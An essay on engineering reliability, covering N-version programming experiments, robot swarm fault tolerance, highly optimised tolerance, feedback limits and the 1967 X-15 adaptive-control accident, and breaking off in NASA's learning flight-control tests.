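The guarantee covers scrambled numbers but not broken rules, so a machine that permanently stops copying will halt the ring. It also allows mistakes during recovery. If permission let a train enter a single-track section, two trains might collide before the ring settled. For a life-critical system, engineers would need to prove that recovery is fast enough, or that nothing dangerous can happen until it is complete.

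### Programs that fail together

Voting protects a system from a worn-out circuit in one of its computers, but three computers that run the same program will all fail on the same faulty line. When one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. This happens in hardware too, and a vibration once disabled all three parts of a triply redundant aircraft system and caused a crash. But giving each computer its own housing, power supply and shielding does a lot to keep hardware failures independent.

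For software, they can ask separate teams to write different programs from the same specification and let the programs vote. This is N-version programming, a deliberate form of degeneracy. Butler and Finelli show how much its promise depends on independence. Suppose each of three versions runs once a second and fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per run. If the failures are independent, the probability that the vote fails within an hour is

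3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is in the ultrareliable range. Without independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the probability lies somewhere between zero and about 10⁻², the chance that any of the versions fails at all. The upper limit is really about half that, because each failed vote takes at least two wrong versions. It is still some 500,000 times the figure for independent failures.

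Even rare shared failures can invalidate the calculation. Suppose two of the versions fail together on one run in a billion, which is only one in a thousand of each version's failures. This adds 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the hourly probability, more than 300 times the independent figure. Engineers would probably have to run the system for decades to see it happen once, so establishing independence by testing is no easier than establishing ultrareliability itself.

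Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs fail independently, using programs that failed often enough to measure. Students at two American universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

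Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the average version failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its results. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Versions from both universities failed together, so shared teaching does not explain these failures. Some parts of the problem were probably just harder than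 others.

### The dispute over the experiment

The method's leading advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process instead of real N-version programming. He wrote in *Software Fault Tolerance* (1990) that the proper method includes rules that isolate the teams, control their communication and require their programs to differ. He and his colleagues also pointed to their own experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

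Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that researchers should count failures on the same input rather than identical faults, because a vote fails when two programs are wrong together. In their experiment, quite different faults had often caused programs to fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not reported how often its versions failed together. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

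The best evidence in the dispute comes from a later NASA project, in which four universities wrote 20 versions of a program using a method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, was on the team that analysed the results, and the team also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Kelly had earlier run an experiment at UCLA with 18 versions, but he used only 100 inputs and may have chosen difficult ones.

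| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | Average version fails | Three voting versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 18 in Knight and Leveson's experiment, even though the failures were not independent. If they had been, the factor would have been about 640, judging from the failure rates of the individual versions. A program that runs once a second and fails once in a million runs would need to improve by a factor of more than three million to meet the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. These experiments give no evidence that voting can provide an improvement that large.

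Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result applied to all software. Their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Still, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in other versions.

One objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions was wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. They replied that a system that gives no answer has failed. That is true of an aircraft's main flight controls, but some systems can safely stop. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two separately written programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs that controlled the slats and flaps disconnected the system, and the crew could still land safely. Separately written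 programs are more useful in such systems because they only have to avoid giving the same wrong answer.

Cost used to discourage engineers from writing many versions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again because language models make each version much cheaper. But versions written by the same model may well share misconceptions, as the students' programs did. Training different kinds of network doesn't guarantee independence either, since the Go program with a vision transformer had the same weakness as KataGo.

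Sussman argues that computer systems are so vulnerable to attack because identical ones are widely used, and he recommends the kind of variation found in living populations. Variation makes it less likely that one attack will disable everything, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest that not enough of it will arise by chance. They recommend following the example of hardware designers, who look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove those causes.

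### A broken robot that holds back the others

A failed part can also disable parts that still work. This is a particular danger in robot swarms, which many researchers had assumed to be robust because they have no leader and contain many identical robots. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested this assumption with ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon.

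Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade. This difference, combined with a rule that made stray robots turn back towards the group, caused the swarm to drift towards the beacon. The swarm needed at least five working robots to move this way.

Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail on purpose and measured how long the others took to leave them behind. A robot that had lost only its motors delayed the others much more than one that had lost all power, which was just an obstacle. The robot without motors kept signalling, so the others kept turning back towards it.

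| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Robot that does not slow the swarm (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One robot without power | 387 seconds |
| Two robots without power | 453 seconds |
| One robot without working motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots without working motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Adding robots does not solve this problem. A larger swarm moves more slowly and must travel further to get clear of a failed robot, so in Bjerknes and Winfield's model the escape time grows in proportion to the number of robots. They assumed that a robot's motors fail after eight hours on average, and that the swarm can tolerate the failure of up to a tenth of its robots. A swarm of 40 then needs almost an hour to escape, during which four or five robots fail on average. Since it can tolerate only four failures, its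 reliability is about 0.5, compared with about 0.9 for a swarm of 20.

The cooling pumps benefited from a fast repair crew, but in the swarm, failures outpace repair as the number of robots grows. Making each robot more reliable helps a great deal. If robots average 24 hours between failures, the swarm in the model can have up to about 70 robots at a reliability of 0.9. These numbers are uncertain, because Bjerknes and Winfield extrapolated from ten robots and assumed the worst kind of failure. Swarms that follow other rules may behave differently, but this counterexample shows that a swarm isn't automatically robust.

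Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, so that working robots can recognise faulty ones and stop them from doing harm. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) points out that switching off or abandoning faulty robots stops them from holding back the rest but also shrinks the swarm. A task that needs a minimum number of robots for a long time will eventually run short of them. Since many robots fail through gradual wear, a swarm could in principle withdraw them for maintenance before they break down.

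## The trade-off between predictability and robustness

An immune system for robot swarms would have to handle faults that its designers never listed. In *Out of Control*, Kelly writes that only a swarm, a mass of semi-independent parts with nobody in charge, can adjust to new stimuli, while a clockwork system can adjust only to those its makers determined in advance. He accepts that nobody can fully predict what a swarm will do, and says that emergent novelty in air-traffic control would be a national emergency. His rule of thumb is to use "clockware" where a job demands supreme control, "swarmware" where it demands supreme adaptability, and a mixture for most tasks.

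Robustness trades off against predictability because a robust system must respond suitably to situations nobody foresaw. Nobody can have chosen those responses beforehand, so nobody can say in advance what the system will do.

A simple rule can determine the response to situations nobody listed, so the last step of the argument does not follow. A thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, even if its designer never thought of a broken window or an open door. The room will predictably stay close to 20 degrees, even though nobody can predict when a door will be opened and the heating will come on.

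The trade-off therefore holds for detailed behaviour, because a system that responds to unpredictable events will do unpredictable things. It need not hold for outcomes, as Dijkstra's self-stabilising ring also shows. *Architecture, constraints, and behavior* (Doyle and Csete, 2011) gives the digital computer as an example. The electrical behaviour of its billions of transistors might look noisy and chaotic to a naive observer, yet computers are the most repeatable complex systems people build.

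However, a predictable outcome always depends on the kind of disturbance. If a draught chills the thermostat's sensor but not the room, the thermostat will overheat the room. Engineers can promise a good outcome only for disturbances they can describe, at least in general terms. For other disturbances, Kelly is right that a fixed rule may fail. But a system with more freedom to respond may also fail, and that freedom alone is no reason to expect a good response.

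### A forest planted for the expected fires

Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimised tolerance" for what results when design or selection fits a system closely to the disturbances it usually meets. Their model is a forest on a grid in which each site holds a tree or stays empty. Before the harvest, one spark lands and burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. Empty sites serve as firebreaks but take up space where trees could grow.

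The same thing happens in a single row of 200 plots. Suppose 99 per cent of sparks land in the first 100 plots and 1 per cent in the other 100, spread evenly within each half. The layout with the highest average harvest leaves every tenth plot in the first half empty as a firebreak and has no firebreaks in the second half. A spark burns about nine of its 190 trees on average, but one spark in a hundred burns all 100 trees in the second half.

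| Layout of the row | Average harvest if sparks fall as expected | Average harvest if sparks fall evenly everywhere | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the expected sparks | 181.0 trees | 136.0 trees | 100 trees |
| The same, with one more gap in the middle of the second half | 180.5 trees | 160.4 trees | 50 trees |
| Best for evenly spread sparks | 174.9 trees | 174.5 trees | 14 trees |

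The best layout is also sensitive to small flaws. If a stray tree grows in the gap between the two halves, the chance of losing more than half the forest rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9.

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, found the same pattern on a 32-by-32 grid. They added trees one at a time, always where the next tree would raise the expected harvest most. The best forests kept live trees on more than 90 per cent of sites after an average spark, far more than a randomly planted forest can. Most fires were small, but very large ones were much more common than under a bell curve. When sparks fell evenly across the grid instead of in the pattern the layout was optimized for, large fires became more frequent than small ones.

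A layout can limit the largest fires with only a small loss in the average harvest. In the row, the extra gap halves the largest fire and lowers the average harvest by half a tree. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, measured this trade-off on a larger grid by giving heavy losses extra weight when they chose the layout. The average harvest fell only from 90.4 to 90.0 per cent of the sites, or to 88.8 per cent with stronger aversion to risk, and fires no longer destroyed the whole forest. Newman and colleagues expected such layouts to withstand flaws and unexpected sparks better too, but did not test this.

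These are toy models, and Newman and colleagues note that the sizes of real forest fires follow a clearly different distribution. The trade-off also depends on firebreaks displacing a significant share of the trees. *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* points out that it disappears on an extremely large grid. In a row of a million plots, leaving every thousandth plot empty removes 0.1 per cent of the trees, and no fire can then burn more than another 0.1 per cent, wherever the spark lands. Protection in an aircraft adds weight, expense and testing time, so the trade-off will usually remain there.

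The model supports neither side of the dispute over evolved software, because a layout has the same weaknesses whether a forester or selection produced it. Thompson's evolved circuit, which worked on one chip within a range of ten degrees, is a good example of a system fitted to the conditions in which it evolved. Predictability does not explain the weakness either. Anyone with a map of the forest can predict exactly which trees a given spark will burn, but the forest is still fragile where it lacks firebreaks because they were placed elsewhere.

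### Feedback and Bode's integral

The forest cannot react to a spark, but a thermostat or an autopilot can react to a disturbance through feedback, by measuring the result of its own actions and correcting the error. The review *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) uses a simple feedback loop to show how far this removes the need to know what the disturbance will be.

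In that loop, the correction keeps growing for as long as an error remains, so the effect of a constant disturbance eventually disappears, whatever its size. The strength of the correcting component can vary a hundredfold without changing the value at which the output settles. The loop is robust to both kinds of change, and its final output is entirely predictable.

Disturbances that keep changing are difficult to correct because a correction takes time to act. If the disturbance has reversed direction by then, the correction pushes the same way and adds to its effect. People often have this problem when they adjust the taps of a shower that responds slowly.

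Engineers measure the effect by the sensitivity S. For a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω, |S(ω)| is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.1 means feedback removes nine-tenths of the error, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it. The table gives |S| for the loop in the review at two strengths of correction, with the loop's time unit taken as one second.

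| Time for one full oscillation of the disturbance | Weaker correction | Correction ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 minutes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 63 seconds | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 20 seconds | 1.10 | 3.32 |
| 6 seconds | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The stronger correction suppresses slow disturbances ten times better, but it more than triples a disturbance that repeats every 20 seconds. The engineer Hendrik Bode discovered the general law behind this in the 1940s:

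∫₀^∞ log|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces the error and positive where feedback increases it. Since the integral is zero, any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others. Csete calls this "conservation of fragility".

In this form, the law applies only to a loop that is linear, meaning that doubling the disturbance doubles the response, and whose settings do not change over time. The loop's response must also die away quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in most physical equipment. If the system would be unstable without feedback, as some fighter aircraft are by design, the integral is greater than zero, so the engineer has to accept more amplification than reduction. The law does not cover a system that gets advance warning of a disturbance and acts before any error appears.

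Within those conditions, engineers can still choose where the amplification goes. Csete advises placing it where uncertainty is small. A designer who knows that a machine rarely vibrates at a certain frequency can accept poor performance there. This requires knowing the controller and its surroundings well, so here predictability helps engineers achieve robustness. Like the forest example, Bode's law describes a conflict between robustness to one disturbance and robustness to another. Neither implies that a more robust system must be less predictable.

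Csete infers that such trade-offs "presumably" dominate and constrain the evolution of organisms too. The caution is appropriate, since cells are not linear and their control systems change with time. Some later work makes the general idea more plausible. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, found that large linear networks cannot be best at both tolerating changes in their connections and performing tasks such as sending information efficiently over long distances. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, looked for fragile points in three models of cell division and found that the fragile points included targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. Neither study shows that living cells obey Bode's equation.

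### When the protective machinery does the damage

The clearest evidence from organisms comes from diseases of their protective systems. The immune system can respond to germs that none of the organism's ancestors met, which is the ability Ackley and Kelly wanted for software. It does this by producing a huge variety of cells that recognise different molecules. Some of these would recognise the body itself, so selection in the thymus destroys the dangerous young T cells, one type of immune cell.

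The body fails to contain some injuries. In primary biliary cirrhosis, one of Csete's examples, immune cells attack the small bile ducts in the liver. Toxic bile acids build up and injure the liver cells. Pressure rises in the blood vessels around the liver, and some may burst. The spleen swells and traps platelets needed for clotting, while the damaged liver makes too few clotting proteins, so any bleeding is worse. Almost every organ can eventually fail, although the original injury was tiny.

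The same conflict arises in treatment. A patient with a transplanted liver needs drugs that keep the immune system from attacking it. Too low a dose lets the body reject the liver, and too high a dose lets infections and tumours grow unchecked.

Anaphylaxis can kill within minutes. After contact with an otherwise harmless substance such as peanut protein, some people's immune systems start to treat it as dangerous. On the next contact, immune cells throughout the body release chemicals that narrow the airways and make blood pressure collapse.

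In animals, as in the robot swarm, a part that keeps working incorrectly can do far more harm than one that stops. A large animal constantly loses cells with no noticeable effect, because other cells divide to replace them. But cancer arises from the same processes of growth and repair. If the controls on division fail in one cell, its descendants can multiply until they kill the animal.

Csete is less dismissive of evolution than Lamport, who also cited auto-immune disease, because she treats such diseases as a drawback of having an immune system at all. People are still better off with one, since children born without a working immune system usually die of ordinary infections unless doctors treat them. The immune system therefore makes people robust to infection but also exposes them to harm when it malfunctions.

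Adaptation during life may shift that balance. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models an ageing immune system that replaces unspecialised cells with memory cells for germs it has met before. In the model, the body gets better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even though no cell is defective. Real immune systems also wear out in other ways, so the model explains at most part of how immunity changes with age.

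Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that when a biological system corrects its components' errors, selection favours good components less strongly, so they may become less reliable. An engineering firm could create the same problem by buying cheaper sensors and relying on a vote among three of them to correct errors.

### What survives when a species survives

The survival of living things for billions of years in a changing world shows that lineages can last, not that each individual is reliable. People who recommend biological methods often take it as proof that the methods are reliable, but a passenger needs one particular aircraft to work. Kelly lists "Individuals don't count" among the sources of a swarm's resilience and mentions the thousands of eggs a frog lays to produce a couple of young. If a pair of frogs lays 3,000 eggs in a lifetime and two of the offspring live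 to breed, the population is stable even though more than 99.9 per cent of the offspring have failed.

People have far fewer young and care for them far better, but their history shows the same difference. By common historical estimates, nearly half of all children died before adulthood until modern times, yet the species still spread across the world. Most children now survive because of clean water, vaccines and other things people designed.

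Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, let the forest model evolve to study such differences. They started with 1,000 random forests, each on a 16-by-16 grid of sites. In every generation, each forest had two offspring, with about one changed site between them. A forest died if a spark left fewer than 40 per cent of its sites with trees, and the fittest of the rest competed for 1,000 places.

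Half the forests were "hares", whose fitness depended only on the single spark of that generation. The others were "tortoises", whose fitness was an average over every possible spark, weighted by probability. The hares soon lost the firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fell. This let them grow more trees, so they usually beat the tortoises and took nearly all the places. Then a spark landed in that corner and killed almost every hare at once. The tortoises took over for a while, until the hares outgrew them again.

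The hares came back only because Zhou and colleagues had reserved 50 places for each type. Without these reserved places, one type took over the whole population within about ten generations, mostly by luck. The tortoises lasted when they took over, but the hares eventually died out. The disaster killed all the hares together because they had become nearly identical, as a fleet of aircraft running the same evolved program would be.

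Natural selection can produce more than hares, even though it cannot calculate an average over events that have not happened. Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with forests that also experienced one spark at a time but mutated slowly. A lineage acquires a protection when its less protected relatives die, and if it changes slowly, it can keep that protection between the rare occasions when it matters.

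This weakens the argument from nature's success more than it weakens Hillis's proposal. His candidate autopilots would crash in a simulator, where millions could fail without killing anyone. Engineers could also test every candidate on rare dangers and reject any that failed, which natural selection does not do. This would produce autopilots that can handle rare dangers, but only if the simulator included those dangers. A program that learns by trial and error in service lacks the simulator's protection, because its failures could kill passengers.

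### Whether engineering methods fail for complex systems

Some scientists would still say that predictable engineering has reached its limits. In *Emergent Engineering*, Krakauer (2019) contrasts five principles of classical engineering with five properties of complex systems such as economies and immune systems. Classical engineering relies on well-understood principles, nearly fault-free components, very low failure rates, predictable ranges of operation and parts that do not adapt. Complex systems have few general design principles, their components often fail, information is poor, small changes can have large effects and the parts never stop adapting. He concludes that engineers should accept many component errors, average them out, aim for good distributions of outcomes and use adaptation instead of suppressing it.

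His examples of success are vaccines, auctions and brain implants. A vaccine contributes very little and relies on the immune system to learn. An auction sets a price without anyone knowing beforehand what each buyer would pay. An implant works largely because the brain adapts to it.

In all three cases the adaptive system already existed. Doctors cannot replace the immune system with a simpler one, so it makes sense to work with its adaptability. The designers of a flight controller can choose how adaptive to make it, and the examples do not show that they should make it more like an immune system. The vaccine itself does not adapt after manufacture, and its makers test a fixed product before they sell it.

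The advice to aim for good averages also needs qualification. Conventional engineers accept averaging out component errors, as three voting computers do, but averaging over final outcomes is not always acceptable. A vaccine that protects 95 per cent of people is a great success, but an autopilot that landed only 95 per cent of flights safely would be a catastrophe. Krakauer wants people to give up the idea of eliminating risk in complex systems. Aviation has never eliminated risk, but its limit on catastrophic failures leaves very little room to relax expectations.

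Large aircraft are also evidence that engineering can handle great complexity. Csete describes the Boeing 777 as having 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. A much simpler version could fly in a wind tunnel. Most of the complexity keeps the aircraft under control in real weather and when parts fail.

Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that complexity in highly evolved systems, biological or technical, arises mainly to create robustness, and that the same complexity can then become a source of new fragility. The blog post *Dijkstra never took a biology course* makes a similar point about ordinary software. Retries, timeouts and backup systems make a service more reliable but also more complicated, and they can fail in new ways. A reader objected that a system with these features does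 more than one without them, so the comparison does not refute Dijkstra's view that reliability requires simplicity. That objection seems fair, because a program that must survive a lost connection needs code for it but can still be the simplest program that does so.

The reply is a sound warning, but it doesn't show that protective machinery does more harm than good. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, gives a reasonable test. Selection can favour a new component if the conditions it protects against have a greater combined frequency and impact than the conditions it makes dangerous.

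Engineers can apply this test to an aircraft, though passing it may not be enough. Suppose a hazard would cause one crash in 10 million flight hours. A protective device removes the hazard but causes one crash in 100 million hours. The aircraft is safer with the device, which prevents nine crashes out of ten. Yet the device causes all the remaining crashes, and they are still ten times as frequent as the one in a billion hours that aviation allows. To reduce them further, the engineers have to understand how the device fails.

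The calculation is harder for a device that changes its own behaviour in flight, because its rate of dangerous failures may change too. NASA faced this problem with the X-15 rocket plane, whose self-adjusting flight controls contributed to a fatal crash in 1967.

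## Controllers that keep adapting in service

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 from 1959 to 1968 to study flight at several times the speed of sound. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, the aircraft's rocket took it towards the edge of space, and the pilot glided back to a landing about 12 minutes later. The tail surfaces steered by pushing against the oncoming air. The dynamic pressure, a measure of how hard that air presses, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot during flight, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971).

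### Why an aircraft might need to retune itself

Suppose a controller compares the aircraft's roll rate with the rate the pilot wants, and moves the tail in proportion to the difference *e*. The factor *K* that sets the size of the correction is called the gain. If each degree of tail movement changes the roll rate by *M* degrees per second every second, then

de/dt = −K × M × e

and a higher gain removes the error faster. But a real tail takes time to move. If each correction takes effect a fifth of a second late, the error dies away only while K × M is below about 7.9. Above that value, the corrections arrive so late that they make the next swing larger.

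The gain can be as high as 3.9 in thin air, where *M* might be 2, but must stay below 0.39 in thick air, where *M* might be 20. A fixed gain that is safe in thick air is therefore weak in thin air. Engineers usually use gain scheduling to deal with this, which means measuring speed and height in flight and looking up the gain in a table prepared beforehand. This requires good air data and knowledge of the aerodynamics, and both were hard to get for an aircraft that flew higher and faster than any before it.

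Honeywell's MH-96, the controller on the third X-15, needed no such table. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the gain had reached its limit. A device called the gain changer measured this oscillation and cut the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. When the oscillation faded, the gain rose again. The MH-96 could thus find roughly the highest stable gain without measuring *M*.

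### Sixty-five flights

The method worked well when an aircraft's aerodynamics changed unexpectedly. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after engineers changed the aerodynamics so much that no pilot could have controlled it unaided. On the real aircraft, NASA coated one side of the horizontal tail with half an inch of experimental material, and the handling stayed the same.

Pilots valued the MH-96 most outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. At other times they rated it about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s. They were less comfortable with how much it hid from them. In an ordinary aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder on the stick as speed falls before landing, and the extra force is a useful warning. The MH-96 removed this warning because it held the nose steady by itself.

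The adaptive controller could also mask its faults. Each axis had two channels, and if one failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. NASA called the system's reliability in flight excellent, with only two persistent failures affecting its performance in 65 flights. The pilot noticed one of them. Technicians found eight more failed components, none of which had affected the flying.

These figures cover only broken electronics. They leave out flights on which working electronics controlled the aircraft badly, and the pilot was killed on the 65th flight. At 12 minutes each, 65 flights also total only 13 hours, too few to estimate a failure rate with much confidence.

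The main weakness was that the gain changer relied only on the oscillation, which other causes could imitate or hide. When electrical noise, turbulence or the pilot's movements looked like the oscillation, the gain fell even though the aircraft needed it. In one case noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot took manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air.

Large commands could instead raise the gain beyond its stable value, because they drove the electronics to their limits and masked the oscillation. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second, and an oscillation that reached that limit sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use up all the movement available for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

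### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the last mission of the third X-15. One experiment on the flight used a motor-driven probe in a wing-tip pod, which nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight before. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events.

| Minutes and seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | Arcing in the probe's motor disturbs the aircraft's electrical system and continues until 3:46 |
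| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
| 1:27 | He switches his main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally |
| 1:33 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, goes beyond the specified angles, and the nose starts to drift right |
| 2:21 | He reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the steering rockets with the left stick but leaves the MH-96 engaged |
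| 3:32 | He reports that the controls feel "squirrelly" |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to swing the control surfaces from limit to limit at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The display showed different information in its two modes. Adams's commands to the steering rockets fit the normal mode better than the one he had selected, so he was probably misreading the display and turning the nose further from where it should have pointed. After he reported on the dampers and before the spin, ground control told him three times that he was doing well.

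### The dispute over the adaptive system

In its 1971 account, NASA attributed what happened after the spin to saturation. The control surfaces were already at their limits, so the system could not damp the motions, which continued until the forces broke the aircraft apart.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more weight on the controller's design. They built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96, then made the right-hand tail surface lose 80 per cent of its effect 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, while the gains began to oscillate. The simulation closely resembled the accident. They concluded that the MH-96 could not adapt to so large a change, and that the crash had exposed its lack of a stability proof.

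However, the simulation shows only that such a failure could have produced a similar crash. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript and a history of the programme. The failure they simulated was permanent, whereas the electrical disturbance on the real flight had stopped before Adams reported the spin. They also replaced the pilot with a simple control loop, so the simulation could not include a misread display. Adams's aircraft rocked its wings too far and recovered from its spin, but the simulated aircraft did neither.

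In 2014 the NASA Engineering and Safety Center reopened the case with a review by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues. In a related paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data to trace the loss of control to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, which together led the pilot to make harmful decisions. Barshi and colleagues add that managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble.

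This makes the adaptive system only one of several causes of the spin, but the evidence that it caused the break-up is much stronger. Adams was out of the spin by then, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that the structural loads came from an oscillation the MH-96 induced. They think he could probably have prevented it by switching the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* is consistent with this, since it calls the electrical fault the initiating event and the control system a contributor.

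The accident casts some doubt on Ackley's hope that self-monitoring will let systems respond to the unexpected. The MH-96 monitored itself continuously and handled unforeseen aerodynamics well. But it treated every problem as a gain that was too high or too low, and the problem on this flight started in the wiring.

### Proving that adaptation stays under control

Since the 1970s, researchers have designed adaptive controllers together with proofs that they remain stable. The proofs usually follow a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The designer finds a quantity that combines the control error with the error in the controller's settings, and shows that this quantity can never grow.

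A small example has only one unknown. Let *x* be the error, which would grow by itself at an unknown constant rate *a*. The controller pushes back with gain *k* and raises the gain as long as any error remains:

dx/dt = a × x − k × x

dk/dt = x²

Now consider the quantity

V = x² + (k − a)²

The rate of change of *V* is 2x²(a − k) + 2(k − a)x², which is zero, so *V* keeps its starting value and *x* can never exceed the square root of *V*. The gain cannot grow without limit, because (k − a)² would exceed *V*. Since the gain rises whenever there is an error, the error must eventually fade.

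If *a* is 2, the error starts at 1 and the gain at 0, then *V* is 5. The error grows to about 2.2 before it shrinks, and the gain settles at about 4.2. The controller does this without identifying *a*. If *a* were 20, the error would reach about 20 before shrinking. The proof guarantees a limit on the error for every *a*, but that limit grows with *a*, so an engineer still has to know roughly how large *a* can be to tell whether the wings will hold.

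The proof also assumes exact measurements and immediate corrections, and the rule can make the system unstable when these assumptions fail. Rapid sensor noise of about 0.1 would raise the gain by roughly 0.01 per second, or 36 in an hour, even though nothing was wrong. If corrections came a fifth of a second late, any gain above about 6.6 would make the error oscillate more and more widely, and the rule would then raise the gain further because the error had grown.

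Dydek and colleagues designed a much more elaborate controller of this kind for the X-15. An ordinary controller provides the baseline control, using gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight path. The adaptive part compares the aircraft's behavior with a model of how it should behave with healthy controls, and adjusts its settings to reduce the difference. When a control surface reaches the end of its travel, the controller calculates how much of the error comes from that limit and adapts only to the rest. Without this correction, it would keep changing its settings to get movement the surface cannot provide.

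The design assumes that engineers know how far each control surface can move, that a damaged surface still pushes in the right direction, and that the aircraft behaves almost linearly near the planned path. It also needs a preset bound on the adaptive settings.

In the simulation, the new controller completed the flight with the same 80 per cent failure that the MH-96 could not handle, and its performance stayed close to normal. It often moved the control surfaces to or near their limits, and the damaged surface could move only 6 degrees either way instead of 30.

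*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) claims that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. One simulated failure is far too little evidence for that claim. The proof accounts for a limit on how far the surfaces move but not on how fast, and the real aircraft's surfaces were moving at their maximum speed when it broke up. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96 and had a better basic controller. Without a test of that basic controller alone, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from adaptation. The name Dydek and colleagues gave their controller is more modest, referring to its scheduled gains and its allowance for limited surface travel.

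### A neural network that learned in flight

NASA later tested a neural network that kept learning during flights of a modified F-15 fighter. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes how engineers simulated damage by changing how the aircraft's canards, two small forward wings, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. This made the aircraft less stable.

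The network only added up its weighted inputs, so changing the weights was much like changing the gains of an ordinary controller. A learning rule updated the weights 80 times a second. To keep the network from adapting to noise, the rule ignored errors up to 120 per cent of those seen in fairly aggressive flying without damage. Engineers also limited the size of the weights, and runtime monitors on a separate processor guarded against unsafe behaviour.

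The table shows how much the strength of the pitch control could fall before the aircraft became unstable, calculated from Bosworth's stability margins.

| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Tolerable fall without adaptation | Tolerable fall with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.00 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.50 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not flown |

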